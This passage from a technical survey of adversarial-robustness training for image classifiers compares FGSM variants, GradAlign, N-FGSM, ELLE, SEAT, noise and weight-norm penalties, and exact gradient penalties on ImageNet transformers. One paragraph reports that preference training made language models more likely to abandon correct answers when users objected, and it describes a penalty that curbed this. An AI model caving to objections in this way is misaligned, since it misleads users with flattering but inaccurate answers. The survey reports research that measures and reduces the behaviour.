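| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a squared L2 gradient penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE's penalty | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at both sizes, and its AutoAttack results of 44.54% and 20.56% show no sign of severe gradient masking. At 8/255, two-step PGD was slightly more robust and takes only 299 operations by the same count. GradAlign had the advantage at 16/255, where some two-step runs collapsed.

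Its main practical weakness is that the penalty's weight needs tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion increased the weight from 0.03 at 1/255 to 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and used different values on SVHN, though they found that a fairly wide range of values worked well at 16/255. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) couldn't find a competitive setting for a WideResNet on SVHN at 6/255 or above, where some or all runs ended close to a constant classifier.

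One possible reason for this instability is that the formula divides by the gradient norms, which approach zero as a classifier becomes constant, and the direction of a vanishing gradient is mostly noise. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, observed this with a large penalty weight. The network became constant, and therefore perfectly linear, but the GradAlign penalty rose to 1 instead of falling to 0.

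Andriushchenko and Flammarion ended their paper by hoping for a penalty that stabilises the gradients without double backpropagation. Estimating both gradients from loss values is impractical, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate that it would take 6,146 loss evaluations for one CIFAR-10 image. They also considered estimating each gradient along a single random direction. The loss values then affect only the sign of the cosine, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. The methods that work either measure a different quantity or drop the penalty.

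### Stronger noise instead of a penalty

The simplest replacement is N-FGSM, from de Jorge and colleagues. It adds noise η to the image, with each coordinate random between −k and k, and takes an FGSM step from the noisy image:

x′ = x + η + α · sign(g(x + η))

By default, k = 2ε and α = ε. Training then updates the weights with an ordinary backward pass at x′. Each step still takes two forward and two backward passes, as in FGSM training, and adding the noise takes almost no time.

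N-FGSM differs from the earlier random start in that its noise can exceed ε and it doesn't clip the result back to within ε of the original image. Clipping would undo much of the attack. For instance, if the noise changes a pixel value by +1.5ε, an FGSM step of size ε brings the total change to either 2.5ε or 0.5ε, depending on the sign of the gradient. Clipping would turn these into ε and 0.5ε, shrinking the gap between them from 2ε to 0.5ε.

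On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM matches GradAlign's robust accuracy in about a third of the time. Under the same kind of PGD attack, N-FGSM reached 48.12% at 8/255 and 27.67% at 16/255, compared with 48.14% and 26.64% for GradAlign. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 44.36% and 19.0% for N-FGSM and 44.11% and 18.4% for GradAlign.

N-FGSM prevents the collapse even though its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, which counts against the theory that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. Plots of the loss around a test image show a nearly linear surface, as with GradAlign, so the noise seems to smooth the loss without an explicit penalty. However, noise alone gives little protection against larger attacks.

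A larger attack step also needs more noise. At ε = 8/255 with noise magnitude k = ε, raising the step size α from 1.25ε to 1.5ε reduced robust accuracy from 49.68% to zero. The default settings failed for a WideResNet at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 10/255 and 12/255 on SVHN. De Jorge and colleagues corrected this with more noise in the first case and a smaller attack step in the others, but someone training a new model wouldn't know in advance which change to make.

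N-FGSM also combines well with other penalties. GAT, for example, penalises the difference between the class scores at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. Adding N-FGSM raised GAT's accuracy under PGD from 50.98% to 51.80% at 8/255 and from 1.25% to 27.87% at 16/255.

### ELLE: comparing three loss values

ELLE, from Abad Rocamora and colleagues, keeps GradAlign's aim but measures linearity without any gradients. If a function is linear, its value at a point between two others is the corresponding weighted average of their values. ELLE checks this at random:

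1. Draw two random points xₐ and x_b within ε of the image in every coordinate.
2. Draw a random number α between 0 and 1 and compute the point between them, x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b.
3. Add λ[L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b)]² to the FGSM loss.

The three points don't depend on the weights, so this is a first-order training step. For a smooth loss, the quantity in square brackets is approximately

−½α(1 − α)(xₐ − x_b)ᵀH(xₐ − x_b)

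where H is the input Hessian. ELLE therefore penalises curvature along a random direction. In the tanh network, the losses at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 are 0.3560, 0.4271 and 0.5010. The average of the outer two exceeds the middle one by 0.0014, which agrees with the formula for a curvature of 0.283. Its square is only 2 × 10⁻⁶, which helps explain why ELLE needs a λ in the thousands. The recommended range is 4,000 to 20,000.

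A variant called ELLE-A applies the penalty only when it seems necessary. It starts with λ = 0 and raises λ to its maximum whenever the linearity error is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise λ decays a little at each step. This improved accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 42.78% to 44.32%.

Training a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs took 5.06 minutes with FGSM, 6.29 with ELLE and 15.89 with GradAlign. ELLE's small overhead is surprising because it needs almost as much arithmetic as GradAlign. Its three extra points each need a forward and a backward pass, which brings Etmann's count to 496 operations for 50 layers, one fewer than GradAlign. ELLE is probably faster partly because a GPU can process the three points together as one larger batch, whereas double backpropagation has to run its passes one after another. Abad Rocamora and colleagues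 also found little overhead with a WideResNet, but a processor that is already fully occupied might gain less from batching.

The extra points take up memory, which the ELLE paper describes as the method's main limitation. The paper also tests replacing x_b with the FGSM point, which training has to process anyway. This also prevented the collapse, but the penalty can then be zero for a loss that isn't linear.

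ELLE can fail if λ is poorly chosen. On CIFAR-10, values of 100 and 1,000 failed to prevent the collapse at some perturbation sizes, and 100,000 reduced robust accuracy for small perturbations. The penalty also can't replace the attack, because random directions mostly miss the direction an attacker would choose. On SVHN at 12/255, accuracy under PGD was 5.07% when ELLE was used without FGSM and 32.17% when it was used with FGSM.

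### SEAT: penalising the tangent error

Li and Yu instead penalise the gap between the loss and its tangent, as Qin and colleagues did, but with a single attack step. Their method, SEAT, adds

λ|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · g(x)|

to the adversarial loss, with λ = 0.5. The attack starts from a random point and takes one sign step to increase both this gap and the margin by which the network is wrong. An optional extra called flooding stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.

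Like the penalty of Qin and colleagues, this one requires double backpropagation unless the program detaches g(x). Li and Yu's algorithm doesn't specify whether it does, but the measured times suggest so. SEAT took 1.5 minutes per epoch, compared with 1.3 for FGSM and 3.3 for GradAlign. With g(x) detached, a step would need 348 operations for 50 layers.

If g(x) were detached, the update would reduce L(x + δ) − L(x) when the loss is above its tangent. This is the whole rise in the loss, whether slope or curvature causes it, so SEAT would then act more like Finlay and Oberman's penalty on that rise than like a pure curvature penalty. When the loss is below its tangent, the update would increase the rise.

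| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 79.5% | 46.8% | 44.1% | 3.3 |
| SEAT | 79.4% | 49.6% | 44.3% | 1.5 |
| SEAT with flooding | 78.9% | 50.9% | 45.8% | 1.5 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.0% | 49.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 |

In Li and Yu's own measurements on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SEAT beat GradAlign under PGD, but its lead almost disappeared under AutoAttack unless training included flooding. Removing the linearity penalty from the full method lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.8% to 42.2%, but the network didn't collapse.

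Li and Yu say that SEAT matches ten-step training with 3% of the training time. Much of that saving comes from training for 30 epochs instead of 100. Each SEAT epoch took 11% as long as a TRADES epoch.

Their results for the PGD-trained baseline are also inconsistent. The network kept 43.4% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 37.9% under Square Attack alone. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher if the network, images and attack settings are the same. The SEAT figures don't have this problem, but an independent evaluation would be useful, especially at larger perturbations.

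### Larger perturbations and longer training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared most of these methods on a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. The table gives their AutoAttack results, averaged over three runs, alongside Etmann's count.

| Training | Operations for 50 layers | AutoAttack at 8/255 | AutoAttack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 199 | 44.81% | 20.59% |
| ELLE-A | 496 | 44.32% | 18.03% |
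| GradAlign | 497 | 44.66% | 17.46% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 496 | 45.05% | 20.48% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 1,099 | 46.95% | 24.77% |

At 8/255, the single-step methods are within a point of each other and about two points below ten-step PGD. N-FGSM is the obvious first choice because it is the simplest and takes the least computation. At 16/255, the gap to ten-step PGD grows to at least four points, so single-step training is still weaker even when it avoids the collapse.

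ELLE is more useful when N-FGSM becomes unstable. De Jorge and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained with N-FGSM on a longer schedule, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested more perturbation sizes over 200 epochs and found that N-FGSM collapsed starting at 8/255 on SVHN and 18/255 on CIFAR-10. ELLE never collapsed in these tests. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM had higher accuracy under PGD than ELLE at 8/255 (41.86% compared with 39.41%) but lower accuracy at 16/255 (13.75% compared with 18.82%).

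Some of the largest perturbations in these tests have little practical relevance. At 26/255, N-FGSM with ELLE-A had only 26.77% accuracy on clean images after the short schedule and 12.03% under AutoAttack, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The SVHN results are more useful. At 12/255, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM raised AutoAttack accuracy from 21.18% to 26.35%.

The collapse is harder to predict on ImageNet. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with a random start collapsed to 0.1%, while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. GradAlign gave no improvement, at 20.3%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with a random start. N-FGSM reached 17.12% with a smaller attack step and a modified learning-rate schedule. The two groups prepared the images differently. Chance may also explain part of the disagreement, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion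 didn't repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

Adding ELLE where there is no collapse can also lower robust accuracy. At 2/255 on ImageNet, Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured 44.54% accuracy under PGD for N-FGSM, 42.61% for plain FGSM and 41.49% for ELLE-A. At 8/255, plain FGSM fell to 5.23%, and N-FGSM with ELLE-A did best at 14.58%, compared with 13.32% for N-FGSM alone. However, adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM reduced clean accuracy from 43.29% to 38.04%.

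## Penalties that need no input gradient

ELLE's penalty uses only loss values, but the method still computes an input gradient for its FGSM step. Other defences avoid the input gradient entirely by adding random noise to the input, limiting the size of the weights, or using directions computed in the forward pass. They all update the weights with ordinary backward passes, but they lack direct information about the direction an attacker would choose.

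### Noise as a derivative penalty

The oldest of these methods trains on inputs with a little random noise added. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this acts like a penalty on squared derivatives. Suppose a network has one output f(x), the loss is ½(f − y)², and ξ is noise that has mean zero and variance η² in each coordinate, independently of the others. For small noise,

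f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f · ξ + ½ ξᵀ(∇²f)ξ

where ∇f and ∇²f hold the first and second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. Put this into the loss, keep the terms up to second order and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero, products of two different coordinates do too, and each ξᵢ² averages η². The result is

average loss ≈ ½(f − y)² + (η²/2)[‖∇f‖² + (f − y)Δf]

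where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives ∂²f/∂xᵢ². (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ in front of the last term, which seems to be a slip.) With several outputs, the first term in the brackets becomes ‖J‖_F², the Jacobian penalty. More generally, the noise adds a multiple of the trace of the input Hessian, as *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) describes.

Bishop drops the term (f − y)Δf. The term has no lower bound, so it would be unsafe to minimise directly, and training on it would involve third derivatives. The justification for dropping it is that a network at the minimum outputs the average target for each input, apart from an error of order η². The difference f − y therefore averages to roughly zero at each input, even if individual targets are far from f. This argument requires small noise, plenty of data, a flexible network and training that gets close to the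 minimum.

Bishop's conclusion that the same function minimises the loss with or without the dropped term is too strong, because a term can be zero at the minimum and still have a slope there. For example, if inputs are spread evenly along a line and the targets are y = x², training with noise gives f(x) = x² + η² away from the ends of the line, but the squared-derivative penalty gives x² + 2η². The term is safe to drop if the function also has little curvature, and it is zero if the function is linear.

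In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) tested the same approximation for noise on the weights. They trained image classifiers with weight noise, with a penalty on the full second-order term, and with a penalty that left out the part Bishop drops. On ImageNet, the last penalty improved test accuracy by 1.6%, while the other two methods gave little improvement. The experiment concerns generalisation, not input noise, but it shows that the dropped part can matter in a modern network.

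For a yes-or-no classifier trained with cross-entropy, Bishop's penalty divides the squared derivative of the predicted probability p by p(1 − p). In terms of the raw score a, the penalty is (η²/2) · p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Training with noise, much like Drucker and LeCun's penalty, therefore penalises input sensitivity only weakly on examples that the network classifies confidently.

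### One random direction among 150,528

A step of training with noise takes no more arithmetic than an ordinary step and about half as much as a step with Drucker and LeCun's penalty, but it samples only one direction.

In a linear model f = w · x, the output is most sensitive to changes along w, so the penalty should shrink w. The part of the weight gradient that does this is (w · ξ)ξ, which averages η²w. A single sample estimates this average poorly, because it points along the random vector ξ and is about √d times as long as the average, where d is the number of input coordinates. For an ImageNet image, √d is 388. Averaging over a batch of 256 images reduces the ratio to about 24. The random projections of Hoffman and colleagues have less of this problem because they choose a direction among the outputs, of which there are at most 1,000.

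Noise is also a weak substitute for an attack of the same length. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for a linear classifier, random noise typically has to be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the predicted class. The result extends to other classifiers if their decision boundaries aren't too curved. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives similar bounds for other kinds of noise.

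Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose any perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace. The predicted factor is √(d/m), so an attacker with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the smallest one. For VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the measured length was on average within 4% of this prediction. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise easily and still be vulnerable to a perturbation that is mostly random.

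Suppose we want noise that disturbs an ImageNet classifier about as much as an attack of Euclidean length 0.5. The noise needs a length of about 194, which means a standard deviation of 0.5 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. Noise of that size would hide most of the image, and Bishop's small-noise approximation would no longer apply. (N-FGSM can use much smaller noise because it follows it with a gradient step.)

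*DIGN* (2026) reports that even when predictions hold up under noise, attack directions can stay aligned across noisy copies of an image, so one perturbation affects several copies. It proposes adding small trainable modules to an already robust model and training them adversarially under noise, which again requires generating attacks during training.

### Limits on each layer's weights

A different approach limits sensitivity in every direction at once. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so in a plain ReLU network

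‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · ‖δ‖

for every input x and every perturbation δ. Spectral normalisation keeps each factor under control by dividing the matrix by its spectral norm. Orthogonality constraints go further and make each layer preserve lengths. Both depend only on the weights, so they need no attacks and no derivatives with respect to the input.

A penalty on the layer norms gives a guarantee that holds at every input, which a penalty at the training points does not. The Jacobian penalty's lower bound on the distance to a decision boundary, m/(√2‖J‖_F), relies on a first-order approximation. Replacing ‖J‖_F with the product of the layer norms removes the need for that approximation.

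The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true sensitivity. Johnson and Rim point out that the two are equal only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 10, so the bound is 100, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true factor is 1.

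Training could replace both of those layers with the identity and satisfy the constraint. Other functions have no such way out. The absolute value is a simple network with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. A network can compute |x| with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second, but each layer then has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms gives a bound of 2. If we limit both norms to 1, the steepest V that a network with one hidden layer can produce is ½|x|, however many units it has, because the two sides of the V use different units and the limit applies to all the units together. The constraint therefore rules out |x|, even though its slope stays within the limit of 1.

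Small overestimates also multiply with depth. If each of 20 layers makes the bound 1.41 times too large, the final bound is about 1,000 times too large. Enforcing that bound makes the network much less sensitive than necessary, and it may fit the data worse.

### Directions from the forward pass

Johnson and Rim wanted to describe the sensitivity of the whole network without differentiating it or constraining its layers one by one. Their method starts from the identity ReLU(z) = ½(z + |z|). Since z and |z| have the same length, a mirror reflection (a Householder reflection) can turn one into the other. This gives

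ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z

where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. For example, if z = (1, −3, −4), then v = (0, −0.6, −0.8). Subtracting the part of z that lies along v leaves (1, 0, 0), which is the correct ReLU output.

Replacing every ReLU in this way splits the network into two parts. The first is the network with all its activations removed, which is the same for every input. The second is a correction that depends on the input and has at most one independent direction per activation layer. Up to scale, the input direction for layer ℓ is

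ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ(ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)

The image and the weights determine the set of directions without a search, and the method recomputes the set in each forward pass.

These directions are less closely tied to the network's real sensitivity than the derivation suggests. The reflection reproduces the ReLU's output at z, but not its slope there. If z in the example moves to (1, −2.6, −4.3), the true output is still (1, 0, 0), but the fixed reflection gives (1, 0.4, −0.3). Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the directions matter for attacks.

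Johnson and Rim tested them on MNIST, where an image has 784 coordinates. Their convolutional network has seven activation layers once max-pooling is rewritten with ReLUs, so there are seven directions per image. AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the images with perturbations up to 10% of the image's Euclidean length. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the subspace spanned by the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

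The subspace is clearly relevant, but this doesn't show that most of each perturbation lies in it. A random subspace of that size contains less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length on average, yet removing that part stopped about one in eleven of the successful attacks. Many of these attacks must have barely crossed the decision boundary, so a small reduction in the perturbation was enough to stop them.

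The training penalty doesn't use the input directions themselves. It takes the difference ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ at each layer and passes it through the remaining layers without their activations, which gives an output vector φ_ℓ. The penalty is

R = Σ_ℓ loss(f(x) + γφ_ℓ, p(x))

where p(x) holds the network's own predicted probabilities and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. It discourages corrections that are large enough to change the prediction. Since the penalty contains only values from forward passes, an ordinary backward pass can differentiate it.

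The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the perturbation's length given as a share of the image's length. The adversarially trained networks used a limit of 0.075.

| Perturbation | Ordinary | Householder penalty | PGD, 3 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
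| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| Seconds per epoch | 5.4 | 12.7 | 13.4 | 110.5 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that the penalty matches adversarial training for perturbations of up to 0.02, but the undefended network loses less than one point in that range, so there is little to defend against. At 0.10 the penalty recovers 17 points, a real gain for a method without input gradients, but three-step adversarial training recovers 21 points in almost the same time. The gap is wider under L-infinity attacks of size 0.1, where the penalty reaches 70.05% and adversarial training reaches 86.47%.

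To check for gradient masking, Johnson and Rim also attacked the network with perturbations made for other networks. At 0.075, accuracy was 94.94% under a direct attack, 97.28% under perturbations made for a second network with the same training, and 98.47% under perturbations made for the undefended network. The direct attack was the strongest, as expected if the gradients are informative. AutoAttack's gradient-free component makes severe masking even less likely.

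All the experiments use MNIST, and Johnson and Rim don't claim that the results carry over to larger images. The work also grows with the square of the depth, because each activation layer needs its own partial pass through all the layers above it. In a plain chain of 50 layers, I − vvᵀ corrections at 49 places would bring Etmann's count to about 2,550 operations per step, compared with 1,099 for ten-step adversarial training.

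### Perturbing an internal representation

Noise is inefficient when the harmful direction could be any of 150,528, but sometimes the designer knows the direction in advance. Fel and colleagues study this case by splitting a network at a chosen layer into an encoder, which produces an internal representation z, and a readout s(z), which turns z into a score. They choose a unit direction v that corresponds to an unwanted concept, such as the background in a photograph of a bird, and penalise the readout for relying on that direction. Their method perturbs z rather than the image, and it is meant to stop the model from using a shortcut, not to resist attacks.

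The gradient penalty squares the derivative of s along v. The alternatives change the representation's coordinate along v by a finite amount and square the resulting change in s. Noise adds a random amount to the coordinate, shuffling replaces it with another example's coordinate, and deletion sets it to zero.

If the readout is linear, s = w · z + b, all four penalties equal (w · v)² times a constant. The constant is 1 for the gradient, the noise variance σ² for noise, twice the coordinate's variance for shuffling, and the coordinate's mean square for deletion. If the representation is fixed, the choice of penalty then makes no difference once λ is adjusted. Fel and colleagues also prove that if a solution can fit the task as well as possible without using v, every penalty leads to solutions that do so at any positive λ.

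The agreement no longer holds when the readout is non-linear, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a, the coordinate along v, is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Penalty | Readout 3a | Readout 3 tanh(5a) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9 | Almost 0 |
| Noise | 0.09 | Almost 0 |
| Shuffling | 18 | 18 |
| Deletion | 9 | 9 |

Both readouts depend entirely on the concept. The second uses tanh, which is flat at +1 and −1, so tests using the gradient or small noise barely detect this dependence. Shuffling and deletion make changes large enough to reveal it.

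The four penalties take similar amounts of arithmetic. With K layers above the chosen representation, Etmann's method of counting gives about 2K extra operations for each. The gradient penalty uses them for double backpropagation, and the others use them for a second forward and backward pass through the readout. The finite-change penalties therefore keep the software advantages of a first-order training step. Forward mode can also compute the gradient penalty, because v is known in advance, but the result must still be differentiated during training.

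Fel and colleagues compared the penalties on Waterbirds, which places photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. The background perfectly predicted the type of bird in their training set, and they measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. With a fixed encoder, accuracy was at least 94% for every penalty, even with a non-linear readout. When they trained the whole network and applied the penalty at the last layer, accuracy ranged from 93% to 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

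The penalties differed more in their effect on the representation. With the gradient and noise penalties, the original detector could still detect the background from z almost perfectly. The deletion penalty contains the coordinate itself, so an encoder can also reduce the penalty by no longer representing the background. That may be undesirable if someone wants to monitor the background later.

A trainable encoder can also avoid a penalty on one fixed direction by representing the background along another, which is a general weakness of penalties that cover only a few directions. Fel and colleagues therefore re-estimated v every 100 steps from a small set of birds shown on both backgrounds.

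The penalties that take less computation did not always work as substitutes. In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues trained language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which made the models more likely to give up an answer when a user objected. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty on the derivative multiplied by the coordinate prevented nearly all of this increase and kept the benefits of the training. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Noise and shuffling gave poor results on the same task.

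## Exact gradient-norm penalties from small networks to ImageNet transformers

Many substitutes for double backpropagation rest on the belief that the exact penalty is too slow for large networks, too weak as a defence, or both. The evidence for this belief came mostly from small classifiers with ReLU units. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained an ImageNet transformer with the exact penalty. Its robust accuracy was within five points of that achieved by adversarial training, and each training step took 63% as long.

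### Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests on small images

To their knowledge, Ross and Doshi-Velez were the first to test double backpropagation as a defence against adversarial attacks. They added the squared Euclidean length of the input gradient to the cross-entropy loss of a network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They used MNIST, a greyscale version of SVHN, and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. For comparison, they trained an undefended network, a distilled one, and one whose training loss was the average of the losses on clean images and on FGSM images at ε = 0.3.

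They attacked each network with perturbed images made for it and with images made for the others. The penalty worked very well against images made for other networks. FGSM training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the perturbation size used in training, but the penalty generally did better beyond that. Results were similar for a targeted version of FGSM, which steps towards a chosen wrong class. On SVHN, combining the penalty with FGSM training gave the best protection against both direct attacks and images made for ordinary networks.

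The penalised networks seemed vulnerable to images made for them directly, and those images fooled all the other networks equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez suspected that these perturbations actually made one digit look like another, so they asked 11 people to label images that had fooled a network. On MNIST, people chose the attacker's target class for 16.4% of the images made for the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the undefended one. On SVHN the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. These results are suggestive, but the study was small, used a different gradient penalty and a shorter training schedule, and left out adversarial training.

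Ross and Doshi-Velez conclude that the penalty improves robustness at least as much as adversarial training, which is a stronger claim than their experiments support. They compared it with single-step FGSM training, which left the networks with input gradients about as large as those of undefended networks. To first order, FGSM training should shrink the gradient, so a step of 0.3 was probably too long for the tangent estimate to hold. They also chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy on images made for other networks, which favours it on the test where it did best. For the multi-step attacks they relied on the human study instead of reporting accuracy, so the paper has no figure comparable to robust accuracy under PGD.

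### Why adversarial training seemed better

Later tests with stronger attacks were less favourable. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with the exact L-infinity penalty classified only about 20% of images correctly under attacks of size 8/255, compared with 54% for seven-step adversarial training. Their faster finite-difference version gave almost no protection on ImageNet at that attack size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Seck, Loosli and Canu, which found that the L1 penalty gave limited robustness compared with adversarial training, and describe the rest of the earlier work as inconclusive or weak on large datasets.

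This was plausible in theory, since the penalty controls the slope only at the training images. The penalty also needed second derivatives, so it seemed more awkward to implement and seemed to give worse results.

But these experiments could not show whether the penalty itself had a weakness or training had failed to optimise it. A network might have large gradients after training because small gradients don't help, or because training never made them small enough.

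### An L1 penalty on clean ImageNet images

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest form of the penalty, with the L1 norm. Their training loss is

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ)‖g‖₁

where g is the input gradient and ε = 4/255. Image classifiers usually rescale pixel values before the first layer, and dividing by σ = 0.225 converts ε to the rescaled units. The term (ε/σ)‖g‖₁ is therefore the tangent estimate of how much an attack of size 4/255 can raise the loss.

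Weighting the clean loss by 0.8 and the estimated rise by 1.2 makes the penalty 1.5 times as strong as equal weights would. Dividing the whole loss by 0.8 gives, to first order, the loss of FGSM training at 6/255.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started from an ordinary pretrained Swin-B transformer, which shortened training from 300 epochs to 100, or from about three weeks to one on eight V100 GPUs. They followed Liu and colleagues' strong adversarial training recipe, including its image augmentation and weight averaging. The adversarially trained network in the comparison also started from a pretrained version and used three PGD steps at 4/255.

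| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 1/255 | AutoAttack at 2/255 | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Exact L1 penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At a perturbation size of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 0.42 points at 1/255, although adversarial training might have done better with smaller training perturbations. Under 100-step PGD, the gap stayed below 10 points for every perturbation size up to 32/255.

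A stronger penalty narrowed the gap a little. Fine-tuning the penalised network for another 30 epochs with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points to roughly 76.2%. Robust accuracy peaked at this setting, so increasing the weight further would not close the remaining 3.6-point gap.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Accuracy was 51.58% under AutoAttack, only slightly below the 54% under 100-step PGD. Adding two more attacks to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by just 0.08 points, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks lowered it by 0.02. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network were much less effective than those made for the network itself, with accuracy at 63.59%. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the perturbations grew. These results make it unlikely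 that masking explains much of the robustness.

### The measured time on a large network

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed all three methods on the same eight GPUs. They count each forward or backward run through the network as one pass.

| Training | Passes | Seconds per batch | Time relative to ordinary training | Etmann's count for 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.749 | 1.00 | 99 |
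| Exact L1 penalty | 5 | 1.848 | 2.47 | 199 |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 8 | 2.943 | 3.93 | 399 |

The count of five for the penalty is close to Etmann's figure for a program that runs the loss's backward pass separately. He counts about four if that pass is shared, so a more efficient program might save some of the time.

Training for 100 epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images would take about 2.2 days with ordinary training, 5.3 with the penalty and 8.5 with adversarial training, if the timed batches held 512 images as in the adversarial training recipe. The penalty adds about three days, which is substantial but not prohibitive.

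These timings show that double backpropagation can scale to large images and modern networks. Memory was manageable too, since the penalised Swin-B trained with batches of 532 images. It probably helped that Swin computes attention within small windows, which keeps the attention matrices small even without a fused kernel.

The timings don't rule out a weaker version of the claim, because they were all measured without mixed precision. Modern training usually combines mixed precision with fused kernels and a compiler, and second derivatives are harder to use with these tools. The tools would only need to speed up adversarial training by 1.6 times as much as the penalty for the two to take equally long per step. The timings also don't include memory measurements, so they don't show how well the penalty would work on a network that barely fits on its GPUs.

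FGSM training is faster than three-step adversarial training and takes about as much arithmetic as the penalty. However, when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B using FGSM with a random start, its robustness collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Even just before the collapse, its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.8 points lower than the penalised network's. This favours the penalty over the basic single-step method, but the comparison doesn't include N-FGSM or ELLE.

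### The test of activation functions

The penalty's success on Swin-B could have had many causes, including the pretrained weights and the modern training recipe. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected the activation function. Swin uses GeLU, a smooth function that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, while most earlier tests used ReLU.

To isolate this difference, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, which multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. The replacement reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they fine-tuned each network, including the unchanged ReLU version, for three epochs. They then trained copies of each for 50 epochs with either the penalty or three-step adversarial training. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255.

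| Activation | Clean accuracy, penalty | Robust accuracy, penalty | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

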